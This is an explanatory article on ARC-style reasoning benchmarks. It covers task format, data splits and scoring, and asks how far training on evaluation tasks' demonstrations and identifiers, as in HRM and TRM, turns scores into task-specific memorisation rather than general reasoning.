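# Telling task-specific memorisation from general reasoning in ARC-style benchmarks

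## How ARC tasks, data splits and scores work

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a benchmark for comparing AI systems, made up of small puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their correct outputs. The solver has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new input. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, introduced the corpus in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He later renamed it ARC-AGI, for "artificial general intelligence". The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that he and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains it and runs a yearly competition.

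Many researchers treat ARC scores as a measure of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. A system can also score well by using a label that identifies the puzzle, a rule fitted to that one puzzle, long familiarity with puzzles of this kind, or a shortcut that happens to produce the right grid. Which of these are possible depends partly on the format of the puzzles, who has access to them, and how the organisers count a correct answer.

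### A task, worked through

An ARC puzzle, or *task*, contains a few *demonstration pairs*, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and one or more *test inputs* for which the solver must supply the output. A single *rule* turns every input in the task into its output. In the invented task below, digits stand for colours and 0 is the empty background.

```
Demonstration 1      Demonstration 2      Test
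input    output      input    output      input    output
0 2 0    0 2 0       5 5 5    5 5 5       0 7 0
2 2 4    2 2 2       0 0 1    0 0 5       3 7 7      ?
0 0 4    0 0 2       0 5 0    0 5 0       3 0 0
```

In the first pair the shape keeps its outline and the two 4s turn into 2s. Several rules would do that: "4 becomes 2", "the larger digit becomes the smaller", or "every coloured cell takes the most common colour". The second pair has no 4 in it, and there a 1 becomes a 5, which eliminates the first two candidates. The last one survives, since three 2s outnumber two 4s in the first input and four 5s outnumber a single 1 in the second. In the test input three 7s outnumber two 3s, so the answer is:

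```
0 7 0
7 7 7
7 0 0
```

Real tasks are usually bigger. A grid can have any height and width from 1 to 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values. In the original corpus, the median height was 9 and the median width was 10. Its tasks had 3.3 demonstration pairs on average and generally one test input. The solver has to choose the height and width of the output grid and fill in every cell, and one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong.

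Chollet originally allowed three attempts per test input, to compensate for slightly ambiguous tasks and mistakes in entering a grid. Both people and machines now get two attempts. Researchers call this measure *pass@2*, where pass@k is the share of tasks, or of test inputs, for which at least one of k submitted answers is exactly right.

A solver's score depends on whether it is calculated over whole tasks or individual test inputs. Under the rule in ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the public repository of task files, a solver must get every test input of a task right to solve it. The 2026 contest rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* instead average over test outputs, so a solver that gets one of a task's two outputs right gets partial credit. The two rules can give different scores on tasks with more than one test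 input, which made up about a third of the candidate tasks that Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tried out on human volunteers in *ARC-AGI-2*.

The k in pass@k counts only the answers a system submits. A system scored on pass@2 may generate hundreds of candidates and choose two by voting. A pass@1000 score measures how often at least one of 1,000 answers is correct, but not whether the system could have picked out the correct one.

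### Why each task has its own rule

Chollet criticised earlier benchmarks because, with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers could make a system that was skilled at a fixed task but could do nothing else. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. This requires problems that neither the system nor its developers have prepared for, so each ARC task has its own rule and gives only a few examples of it.

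People wrote most ARC tasks by hand because, if one program had generated them all, a developer who reverse-engineered it could solve the whole benchmark. For ARC-AGI-2, the second version, reviewers compared the tasks by eye and flagged any pair as redundant if they judged that a single program would probably solve both.

Different rules can still share parts, and Chollet warned in 2019 that overlapping concepts might leave the corpus open to shortcuts. He hoped public competitions would reveal them, and the first, in 2020, partly did. Its best entry solved about 20% of the private tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that all the entries together solved 49%, counting every task that any team got right. The successful entries mostly used variants of brute-force program search, in which a computer tries combinations of ready-made grid operations until one fits. This can work even when a rule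 is new to the solver, because the rule may still be a short combination of familiar operations.

Every test requires some prior knowledge. Chollet tried to limit ARC to *core knowledge*, a term from developmental psychology. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes it as concepts that all people share and acquire very early, typically before the age of four. Much of it concerns objects: seeing touching or same-coloured cells as one object, recognising that object through noise or when something partly covers it, and expecting objects to affect each other on contact. The tasks also call for counting, comparing and sorting, with quantities below about ten, and for elementary geometry such as lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, and the difference between inside and outside. Chollet also included goal-directedness, because some input and output grids look like the start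 and end of a purposeful process, though he thought a solver might manage without it.

The invented task above needs only counting and the ability to tell coloured cells from background. No task uses language or facts about the world. The list helps distinguish reasoning from memorisation because it sets out what knowledge a solver may fairly use. For example, core knowledge includes the fact that shapes can have mirror images, but not advance knowledge that a particular task mirrors its shape. Chollet conceded, however, that the nature of innate human knowledge is an open problem and that ARC may not capture it well, so the boundary is less firm than the list suggests.

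### The sets of tasks

The organisers divide the tasks into sets, a division that machine-learning researchers call a *data split*.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Everyone |
| Semi-private evaluation | 100 | 120 | The organisers; outside model providers receive the tasks during testing |
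| Private evaluation | 100 | 120 | A small number of trusted parties |

The figures in the ARC-AGI-1 column come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*. Chollet counted 200 private tasks in his 2019 paper, but the organisers now list 100 private tasks and a semi-private set of 100 that they introduced in mid-2024.

Published figures for the size of the ARC-AGI-2 training set differ. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, Chollet and colleagues give 120 tasks for each of the two hidden sets but no number for the training set. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues describe the training set as 400 tasks imported from ARC-AGI-1. The task files that ARC Prize distributes show that it has 1,000 tasks, a mixture of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and new ones, and the table in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* gives the same number. The total across all sets is 1,360 tasks. Because the training set includes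 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, anyone who trains a system on it and then reports a score on ARC-AGI-1 has to check which tasks occur in both.

The training tasks teach the format and the core knowledge. The public evaluation tasks are for testing systems that have never seen them. ARC Prize asks developers not to study these tasks during development or repeatedly adjust a system in response to its score on them, but relies on developers to comply. The organisers use the semi-private set to test commercial models, which run on their makers' own computers, so every test sends the tasks to an outside company. ARC Prize requires these companies to agree not to retain any of the data, but acknowledges that some leakage may still occur over time. The private set decides the final ranking of the yearly competition, in which entries run without internet access.

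The sets also differ in difficulty. On ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks have generally been easier than the private ones, so a system may score lower on hidden tasks without having memorised anything. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers used human trials to balance the three evaluation sets, whose average human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point. They did not balance the training set, which contains the tasks that most people solved easily and others that the organisers never fully tested on people.

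*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third version of the benchmark in March, replacing the fixed puzzles with interactive, turn-based games. The player receives no instructions and has to discover how each game works and what counts as winning.

### Ways to answer a task

Some solvers use a neural network that takes in the grids and predicts the output grid cell by cell, without stating a rule. Others write a program, run it on the test input and submit the result. For the invented task, the program would count the non-zero values, find the most frequent one and write it into every non-zero cell. The advantage of a program is that the solver can first test it on the demonstration inputs and discard it if it fails to reproduce their outputs. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* that about 9% of the programs that passed this check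 still gave a wrong test output.

Li and colleagues call the program-writing approach *induction* and direct prediction *transduction*. (The *transductive protocol* is different. It means training on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks while withholding their test outputs.) They trained one model for each approach, starting from the same network and using the same artificial problems, and tested both on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. In their stronger pair, the program writer solved about 19% and the direct predictor about 15%. A combination that used direct prediction only when no program fitted the demonstrations reached 26.5%, because the two models tended to succeed on different tasks. Repeated training runs from different random starting points gave the same pattern. Two systems with similar scores and identical training data can therefore solve quite different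 sets of tasks.

Solvers also differ in how they use the demonstrations. A large language model can read them *in context*, meaning that they are included in its input with the test grid and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. ARC Prize tests commercial models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in this way. The model receives the task and returns a grid, and by default it cannot run code or search the web. It may write out long reasoning first. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write), while the slower Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. Such long reasoning can include an explicit statement of the rule, so the distinction between predicting a grid and writing a program is less clear for these models. They also have the highest scores. By February 2026, Deep Think had passed 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and reached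 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026).

Alternatively, a system can use *test-time training*, which updates its weights by training briefly on a task's own demonstration pairs before it answers that task. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) turns each demonstration into a practice question. For the invented task, this method would hide the output of the first pair, show the second pair as an example and train the model to predict the hidden grid. It would then swap the pairs' roles and repeat.

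Two pairs are very little training data, so the method adds *augmentations*, new versions of the task with all its grids rotated or flipped, or with the colours swapped. If every 2 in the task becomes an 8, the most-common-colour rule still holds. On 80 tasks from the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set, a model with a billion weights solved 5% when it only read the demonstrations and 29% when it also trained on them. This model predicted grids directly and still had demonstrations in its input when it answered, so one system can combine several of these approaches.

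The score records only whether the final grid is right. In the invented task, a solver could paint every coloured cell the colour of the first one it meets, reading from the top left. It would reproduce both demonstrations and get the test right without counting anything. A model's score on a whole benchmark may likewise not show how it found the answers. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small neural network, scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025, according to its developers. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model still reached 31% when retrained on only the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation tasks. Most of its score therefore came from training on the same tasks it then had to answer.

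## What "no training overlap" does and does not rule out

HRM's developers withheld the answers to the evaluation tasks during training, but most of its score came from training on other parts of those same tasks. A developer who reports no overlap between training and test data may mean only that the training data lacked the answers, or may mean something much stronger, such as that it contained no part of the test tasks.

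### Seven levels of overlap

The most direct overlap is with the *test output*. If the correct grid is in the training data, a model can reproduce it without working out any rule. Researchers checking for this have to search for rotated, reflected and recoloured copies as well as exact ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for the hard Sudoku puzzles they used alongside ARC in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, making sure that no test puzzle was a transformed version of a training puzzle. Outsiders cannot search the training data of a commercial model, so they need unpublished tasks.

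A *test input* can help a solver choose between rules, even though it does not contain the answer. Someone who had guessed "4 becomes 2" from the first pair of the invented task would find no 4 in the test input and have to reconsider. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, the developer mvakde describes making such corrections while solving puzzles by hand. This led mvakde to train a small network to predict the input grids as well as the outputs, including the inputs of the test pairs. It scored 27.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde presents an improved version that scored 44% when trained to predict only outputs and about 40% when trained to predict inputs as well. Predicting inputs evidently did little to help this model, although the comparison does not separate the effect of test inputs from that of the other inputs.

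A test task's demonstration pairs reveal its rule, as far as a few examples can, so training on them can put that rule into a model's weights before anyone asks for an answer. If the developers publish the code that builds their dataset, anyone can check whether the dataset includes the evaluation tasks. Retraining without those tasks would show how much they contributed, but some models cannot attempt a task unless they have trained on it.

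A *task identifier* is an arbitrary label that contains no information about the task's rule. Training can associate it with the task's demonstration pairs, and the model can then use the label to select which rule to apply. Developers can check for this by listing every identifier whose embedding changes during training. Confirming that the training and evaluation sets use different labels is not enough, because a developer may train on tasks from both.

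Another task may follow the *same rule*, so a model only has to recognise which of its known rules applies. A search for matching grids will miss this, because two tasks can share a rule without sharing a grid. The ARC-AGI-2 reviewers looked for such pairs by eye. If someone has written a program for each task, a researcher can also run every program on the other tasks' demonstrations to see which ones fit. Sometimes the second task is a copy of the first, and it may include the test output. The overlap between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 is a good reason to follow mvakde's advice not to mix the two versions before testing on public evaluation tasks.

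Tasks share *concepts*, such as symmetry or counting, by design, and ARC Prize (2025) intends the training tasks to teach them. A model can therefore learn the components of a rule from other tasks, but it still has to find the right combination. To measure how much a model depends on having met a concept before, a researcher could leave every task about that concept out of training. The researcher would first have to sort the tasks by concept, as ConceptARC does for its 160 ARC-style tasks.

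The least direct overlap is in *format and task distribution*, meaning the coloured grids, their usual sizes, and the kinds of rule that ARC tasks tend to use. Familiarity with these can help a model guess well on a task whose rule is new to it. One can test for this by changing the distribution and measuring how far the score falls.

*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on arithmetic puzzles instead of ARC tasks. Each puzzle gives some digits and the final value of a calculation, and the model has to fill in the missing operators. Every test puzzle used a combination of digits that was absent from training. A retrained HRM solved 92% of the puzzles with final values in the range covered by training, 0 to 101, but 13.8% of those with values from 102 to 201. Puzzles with larger values may be harder in themselves, but the paper's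 own model still solved 71% of them. The claim "no test puzzle in the training data" would be true for both of HRM's scores.

### What HRM trained on

HRM's training data came from 960 tasks: the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the 160 ConceptARC tasks, and the 400 public evaluation tasks on which its developers later tested it. They trained it on both the demonstration and test pairs of the ARC training tasks, but for the evaluation tasks they used the demonstration pairs and withheld the test outputs. With about 3.3 demonstrations each, the evaluation tasks alone supplied roughly 1,300 solved examples, and the developers made more from these by shifting, rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids.

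HRM's software splits each task into separate input-output pairs and gives each pair an identifier that combines a task code and an augmentation code. If the invented task had been in the evaluation set, HRM would have trained on its two demonstration pairs under one identifier and on up to 1,000 altered versions of them under other identifiers. At test time, the network would have received the grid of 7s and 3s with its identifier but without the demonstrations, so any information about the rule would have had to come from training.

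| Level of overlap with the evaluation tasks | Present in HRM's training? |
|---|---|
| Test output | No |
| Test input | In the dataset, but probably not used for learning |
| Demonstration pairs | Yes, for all 400 tasks |
| Task identifier | Yes, for every label used at test time |
| Same rule in another task | Unknown |
| Same concepts | Yes, by ARC's design |
| Same format and distribution | Yes, including tasks from the evaluation set itself |

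The entry for test inputs is uncertain because descriptions of the method differ. Wang and colleagues write that they started with "all demonstration pairs along with test inputs from the evaluation set". Shakhvalieva and colleagues, who reused HRM's data-processing code, say that the test input plays no part in training. Most likely, the test inputs are in the dataset so that the software can assign identifiers to them. HRM learns by comparing its predicted output with the correct one, which it can't do for a test input without an answer.

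In its August 2025 analysis, ARC Prize concluded that HRM's training data involved no leakage, because the score depends on the test pairs of the evaluation tasks and HRM never trained on those pairs. The same analysis attributes most of HRM's performance to "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks used at evaluation time". These two claims are consistent if "solutions" means rules that the model learned from the demonstrations, rather than the output grids on which it was scored.

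Some readers were still surprised. In most of machine learning, researchers do not train on any part of the evaluation set, and readers could not tell from the HRM paper's emphasis on "only 1000 training samples" that about 400 of them were evaluation tasks. ARC's vocabulary added to the confusion, because "training" can refer either to a set of tasks or to the demonstration pairs inside any task. An earlier version of the paper said that training began with "all input-output example pairs in the training and the evaluation sets". A reader who did not know that "example pairs" meant demonstrations could take this to mean training on the answers.

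Others understood the method and objected to it. In a comment reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), a writer called N8 Programs admired HRM's architecture but called its ARC method a "red flag". ARC is supposed to test whether a system can pick up a rule from a few examples, whereas HRM learned a collection of rules in advance and used a label to recall the right one. N8 Programs also objected that HRM trained on both the training tasks and the harder evaluation tasks, so its score could not show whether practice on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.

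### Two meanings of "transductive"

Developers of later recursive models, which like HRM apply a small network repeatedly to improve an answer, kept the same arrangement. Shakhvalieva and colleagues described it in September 2026 as the "transductive protocol". Each demonstration pair, including those from evaluation tasks, becomes a separate training example, and the model receives no demonstrations when it answers. The researchers call the learned task embedding "the only channel connecting these demonstrations to the held-out test input". Their model scored 59.5% pass@2 on ARC-AGI-1 under this protocol.

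The name follows an older use of "transductive" in machine learning, for methods that have the particular test cases available while they are learning. In this sense, the word describes what a model trains on. ARC researchers also use it to describe how a model answers. Li and colleagues, for example, use it for direct prediction. ARC Prize used this second sense when it called HRM "purely transductive".

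HRM is transductive both in how it answers and in how it trained, which makes the two senses easy to confuse, but a model can be transductive in only one. A language model that reads the demonstrations and predicts a grid with its weights fixed is transductive only in how it answers. If a program-writing model trained on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations, it would be transductive only in how it trained. Even people who build these systems mix up the terms. mvakde used the word for models that read all of a task's grids at once, then added a note saying this was wrong. When a paper calls a model "transductive", the reader still has to find out whether the evaluation tasks were in its training data.

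### Do the identifiers overlap?

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a successor to HRM with a single network of about 7 million parameters, also looks up an embedding for each task. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) studied a public copy of TRM and found that it solved 40% of the evaluation tasks with the correct identifiers and none with the wrong ones. They added that this did not imply label leakage in the usual sense, because "evaluation IDs do not overlap with training IDs", a statement that appears to contradict the discussion above.

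"No training overlap" cannot mean that the evaluation identifiers played no part in training, because that would make the reported result impossible to explain. A task embedding is a list of numbers that acquires its meaning through training. Without training, an evaluation task's embedding would keep its starting values, and the correct identifier would be no more useful than a wrong one. Only that task's demonstration pairs could have taught the model what the identifier stood for.

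The sentence makes sense if "training IDs" means the IDs of tasks in the public *training set*, which shares no IDs with the evaluation set. But the model's *training process* used IDs from both sets, so every evaluation ID that worked at test time had appeared in training. Roye-Azar and colleagues are right that the model had no test outputs to memorise, but it did train on the correct outputs in the same tasks' demonstration pairs.

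### Is it fair to train on the demonstrations?

The fullest defence of the practice comes from mvakde, whose own model also trains on the evaluation tasks. With support from other researchers' work, the argument runs as follows:

1. ARC gives the demonstration pairs of every test task to every solver.
2. Each task has its own rule, so a solver has to learn something from those pairs during the test.
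3. Updating a model's weights is as fair a way to learn from them as reading them in context.
4. The score depends only on the test outputs, which remain hidden.
5. A model may therefore train on the demonstration pairs of test tasks.

The first premise describes ARC's format. The second follows from how ARC tasks are designed, though it leaves open how the learning should happen. *How to Train Your HRM*, a study of HRM training schedules, goes further and treats weight updates on the evaluation tasks as necessary. They are necessary for HRM, which has no other access to the demonstrations, but not for a model that reads them in context.

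mvakde supports the third premise by pointing out that the ARC community has long allowed and encouraged test-time training. The fourth premise is a factual claim about each experiment, and it appears to hold for HRM. mvakde also argues that "training on test" properly means training on test outputs. Neither HRM nor mvakde's model did so.

ARC Prize's rule that "the test taker must not know what the test will be" does not appear to forbid training on the demonstrations. mvakde takes the "test taker" to be the system's designer, who could otherwise build in knowledge of particular tasks. The context favours this reading, since the sentence introduces a passage in the testing policy on keeping the evaluation data private. ARC Prize also tested HRM on hidden tasks in a single run that included both training and answering, so it evidently did not regard this training as a breach.

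The argument rebuts the charge that HRM had the answers, but it does not show that HRM faced the same test as a solver given one new task at a time. Akyürek and colleagues updated their model only temporarily for each task, whereas HRM learned from all 400 evaluation tasks together before it was tested on any of them. mvakde lists this among the criticisms of the practice and accepts it as valid, with reservations.

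The difference matters because training on one test task can help a model solve another. Suppose another evaluation task required the solver to paint each separate shape in its own most common colour. Its demonstrations would be good practice for the invented task, which requires the same kind of counting, but a solver given only the invented task would never see them. With joint training, a model can learn in this way from 399 other tasks, all from the set on which it will be scored.

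Two sets of experiments suggest that training on many tasks together helps considerably. When mvakde trained a separate model on each task, the score fell from 44% to 20%. *How to Train Your HRM* compares fine-tuning on all tasks together with a further stage that fits a specialised model to each task. The best results came when the joint stage used at least twice as much test-time compute as the specialised one. Neither finding isolates how much the other *test* tasks help, because mvakde's separate models also lost the public training tasks, and the joint stage in the HRM study included training tasks as well as evaluation tasks.

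A fairer comparison would start with a model trained only on the public training tasks. For each evaluation task, a fresh copy of that model would be given one new identifier and trained on that task's demonstrations. Its answer would be recorded and the copy discarded. N8 Programs, a commenter, proposed nearly the same procedure for HRM, in which about three demonstrations would be augmented into 20 or 30 examples and used to tune a new identifier at test time. N8 Programs expected a similar score and thought this would be fully in the spirit of ARC.

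Time limits have already led some developers to train in two stages. McGovern (2025) calculates in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* that full training of TRM takes about 750,000 weight updates, while the ARC Prize competition's time limit allows about 15,000, each on half as many examples. McGovern therefore starts from a model trained on public tasks and fine-tunes it on the competition tasks. This keeps the hidden tasks out of the long first stage, but a developer could still train on all of them together in the second.

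A high score also does not seem to require mixing evaluation tasks into the main training. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) trained an image-processing network from scratch on ARC data alone, then used test-time training to adapt it to unseen tasks. The network reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the 59.5% that Shakhvalieva and colleagues obtained by training on all the tasks together. The two networks differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much joint training helps.

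The order of training also affects comparisons with language models. Wang and colleagues compared HRM's 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 with the 34.5% scored by OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a language model that receives each task in its prompt. HRM's advantage was training on the evaluation tasks, and o3-mini-high's was extensive earlier training on other data. After criticism of similar comparisons, mvakde removed language models from the charts and kept only systems that also train on the test tasks' demonstrations.

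## Memorising, fitting a single task, and reasoning in general

The test outputs were withheld, so HRM's score cannot come from stored answers. Other explanations remain, and researchers use the words "memorising" and "reasoning" for more than one of them. A solver that produces the right grid may be doing any of five things, or several at once.

| What the solver does | A test it passes | A test it fails |
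|---|---|---|
| Recalls a stored answer | The original test input | A new test input under the same rule |
| Recalls a stored rule for a known task | New test inputs for that task, even without demonstrations | The same test input with demonstrations of a different rule |
| Fits a new rule to one task's demonstrations | A task that nobody prepared it for, given time to train on it | Learning a second, related task faster than the first |
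| Recombines known concepts | A new combination of concepts that it has met separately | A rule that depends on a concept it has never met |
| Infers unfamiliar rules by a method that works across tasks | Varied new tasks, some with unfamiliar concepts, from a few examples each | A task with too few demonstrations to settle the rule |

Changing one cell of the invented task is enough to show whether a solver has only stored the answer. If the top 7 in the test input becomes a 3, three 3s outnumber two 7s, so the whole shape should turn into 3s. A solver that has stored the rule will recount and answer correctly, but one that has stored the old answer will still fill the shape with 7s.

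A researcher can test for a stored rule by keeping the test input the same and changing the demonstrations so that every shape takes its *least* common colour. A solver that works from the demonstrations should now answer with 3s. HRM would not change its answer, because it receives no demonstrations at that stage. For the same reason, HRM could pass a test that a careful reasoner would fail. If the second demonstration pair is removed, "the larger digit becomes the smaller" fits the remaining demonstrations as well as the majority rule does, so anyone working from them has to guess. Regular success on such tasks would suggest that the solver already had the rules.

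CompressARC is a very small network that trains from scratch on one puzzle at a time. It can learn a new rule, but nothing it learns from one counting task carries over to the next, so it would need as much training for the hundredth counting task as for the first.

Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, tested recombination directly, using artificial puzzles instead of ARC tasks. Each puzzle required a model to apply one of 1,500 grid-updating rules one, two, four or eight times in a row, but each rule appeared in training with only one of these four numbers. A model with a separate table entry for every pairing of rule and number solved 53.9% of the puzzles for pairings in its training data and 0% for new pairings, whose entries had never been trained. A second model built most of each entry from one vector for the rule and another for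 the number, which allowed it to recombine them, but only occasionally. It solved 58.9% of the puzzles for trained pairings and 3.7% for new ones.

No sharp line separates recombining concepts from inferring unfamiliar rules. Any rule that a solver can express is a combination of things it already has, even if these are only comparisons between single cells. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet argues that adapting to novelty takes a stock of reusable functions and the ability to combine them into a new program. He contrasts this with the "memorize, fetch, apply" pattern of earlier language models, which in his view retrieved whichever stored program matched the prompt. Recombining concepts and inferring unfamiliar rules differ only in how far the required program is from anything the solver started with.

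### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet's 2019 paper includes that distance in a formal definition of intelligence. He begins by separating intelligence from *skill*, which is how well a system performs a task and which developers can "buy", as ARC Prize still puts it, with built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*: how effectively a system turns what it starts with, and what it experiences, into skill at tasks that demand something new. In simplified form:

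```
I  =  average over tasks T of  [ w × θ × GD / (P + E) ]
```

- **I** is the system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks, and **T** is each task in turn.
- **w** is the value that the person doing the measuring places on T.
- **θ** (theta) is the level of skill that counts as success on T.
- **GD** is *generalisation difficulty*, the share of the solution that is still missing once one has the system's starting state and the simplest rule that does best on the training examples.
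- **P** stands for *priors*, the share of the solution that the system already contains before it begins the task.
- **E** stands for *experience*, the new and relevant information that the system receives in training, again as a share of the solution.

The full version also averages over the sequences of examples that could bring the system to the required skill. The "shares" are shares of program length, because Chollet measures a solution by the length of the shortest program that would produce it.

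In the invented task, the simplest rule that fits the first pair is something like "4 becomes 2". That rule barely helps with the test input, so nearly all of the counting rule is still missing and GD is high. The second pair eliminates that rule and brings the simplest fitting rule closer to the right one. GD falls and E rises, and both changes reduce the credit for solving the task.

No general procedure can find the shortest program for a given purpose, so researchers cannot calculate I for a real system. ARC is designed to keep the other terms roughly constant. Relying only on core knowledge limits P, giving few demonstrations limits E, and using a new rule in every task should keep GD high. An ARC score measures skill under these conditions, and it can be a proxy for efficiency only to the extent that they hold.

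A system can solve a new task because its developer built in knowledge of that task, even if the task never appeared in the training data. Chollet distinguishes generalisation to situations that are new to the system from *developer-aware* generalisation, to situations that are new to both the system and its developers. Suppose a programmer solves the invented task by hand and writes a program that applies the majority rule. The program has never processed the task before, but the programmer did the generalising. Chollet's formula accounts for this by treating everything in the system's starting state, including its code, as priors. Vahdati and colleagues describe developer-aware generalisation in terms of test tasks that differ from any training data. That condition is too weak by itself, because it doesn't rule out knowledge the developer built in.

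The formula does not include computing time. E counts information, so a thousand passes over the same three demonstration pairs do not increase it. Chollet mentioned computation, time and energy as other kinds of efficiency that one might want to include. Augmenting the data with recoloured copies of a task adds no new facts about the task, but it does introduce a prior, the developer's belief that the rule does not depend on particular colours. That belief is sometimes false.

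*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue with a similar title to Chollet's paper, doubts that his definition captures the whole intuitive notion of intelligence. It grants only that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. That weaker claim is enough for judging ARC solvers, because one can ask how much of a solution a system had in advance without deciding whether skill-acquisition efficiency is all there is to intelligence.

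### Three hard cases

HRM and TRM each store task embeddings in a table much larger than the network that uses it. According to Zhao and colleagues, the table holds about 448 million numbers on ARC-AGI-1, while the networks in this family have between 7 and 27 million. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that TRM works like a "neural hash map", in which the identifier is a key, the embedding is a stored program, and the small network is an interpreter that runs the program. They inferred this from TRM's failure when given wrong identifiers and did not examine the embeddings.

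If they are right, TRM recalls stored rules when it answers. Training put those rules in the table by fitting them to the demonstrations, which is a different activity on the list of five. The finished network therefore fails the test with altered demonstrations, but the training procedure could pass if someone reran it on the new demonstrations. In his formal scheme, Chollet separates an *intelligent system* from the *skill program* that the system produces for a task, and he measures the intelligence of the system. The finished network and its table are more like the skill program, so a fair assessment has to include the training that produced them.

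The size of the table is a poor guide to how much the model has memorised. The table has a separate entry for every rotated or recoloured version of a task, and these entries overlap heavily. Zhao and colleagues replaced a table of 449 million numbers with a memory of 1.5 million, which built each entry from shared vectors for the task, the rotation or reflection, and the colours. In a single run, the smaller version scored 79.3% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set, compared with an average of 78.5% for the full table. Both versions also trained on many artificial examples of the public training tasks.

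Suppose a person has practised a thousand similar puzzles, none of which used the majority rule, and solves the invented task at a glance. They have no stored answer or rule for it, but practice has taught them that ARC tasks often involve counting, and they try the most likely rules first. In Chollet's terms, practice has raised their priors for the task, so their correct answer is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a novice.

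One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* had always thought of intelligence as a capacity rather than a process. On that view, practice leaves a person's intelligence unchanged but affects how much a researcher can learn about it from the puzzle. To learn more, the researcher could give the expert and the novice a puzzle built on a concept that appeared in none of the thousand practice puzzles. If the expert's advantage disappeared, practice had mainly taught them concepts to recombine. If the expert still found the rule faster, they had also learned something about how to look for rules.

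HRM is closer to a person who had studied the test puzzles' own demonstrations beforehand and worked out the rules.

**A program search over hand-written operations.** A solver might try combinations of 100 grid operations that its developer chose after studying the public training tasks. ARC researchers are encouraged to use the training tasks this way, according to *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*. The solver has no stored rule for a hidden task, so it combines the known operations to find a new rule that fits the demonstrations. There are a million possible three-step programs and ten billion five-step ones.

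The solver's success depends heavily on its list of operations. If the list includes "find the most common colour" and "recolour every non-empty cell", the invented task takes two steps. If it includes only operations on single cells, the solver has to build counting out of them and will probably run out of time. An operation called "fill each shape with its most common colour" would supply the entire rule.

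The search procedure is the same in all three versions, so the differences in performance come from the developer. Some hand-written operations are still legitimate, because ARC assumes that solvers can count and recognise objects. Less credit is due to the search as its operations become more specific, and none is due when one of them contains a solution the developer had already worked out. The solver will also fail any task that needs an operation the developer did not foresee and that the search cannot build from the others.

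### Does storing one program per task rule out reasoning?

In the thread that Kellogg reproduced, N8 Programs complains that HRM recalls its rules by label. One could easily extend this complaint to argue that HRM does not reason because it stores one program per task, but that follows only if the stored items are separate programs, running a stored program is not reasoning, and no reasoning took place before the program was stored.

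The evidence for separate programs is mixed. TRM scores zero when given wrong identifiers, which shows that it needs the right embedding, but not that the embedding contains a whole program. HRM lost about a quarter of its score when ARC Prize removed the other tasks from its training, so it must have learned something from those tasks that also applied to the evaluation tasks.

Zhao and colleagues supply stronger evidence of a shared component. They froze the weights of a network trained on ARC-AGI-1. For each new ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, they added 512 numbers and trained only those on the puzzle's demonstrations. The system solved 39.7% of 233 unseen puzzles from the public training set, and 20.3% with only 32 numbers per puzzle. So few numbers can specify a rule only if the shared network already contains most of what is needed to apply it. In this system, at least, the numbers stored for each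 puzzle resemble settings for a shared program more than a complete program.

ARC chiefly tests whether a solver can find a rule, so running a stored program is not the kind of reasoning it is about, even when the program is difficult to run. Running one can take work. Applying the majority rule to a new grid means counting its cells, and many ARC-AGI-2 rules have several steps that depend on each other. TRM, however, seems to do little extended work of this kind on ARC-AGI-1. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that it scored 38.25% after the first of its repeated passes and 40.5% after the fourth. For HRM, ARC Prize found that repeated refinement mattered more during training than when the model answered.

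The argument fails on its last assumption, that no reasoning took place earlier. Before training, HRM had no rule for any evaluation task. After training, it produced the right output for about 40% of them, on grids whose answers it had never received. Unless those successes came from shortcuts, training had found each rule from about three examples, which is what a solver has to do on the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues describe networks such as HRM as fitting their weights to encode a program that solves the task.

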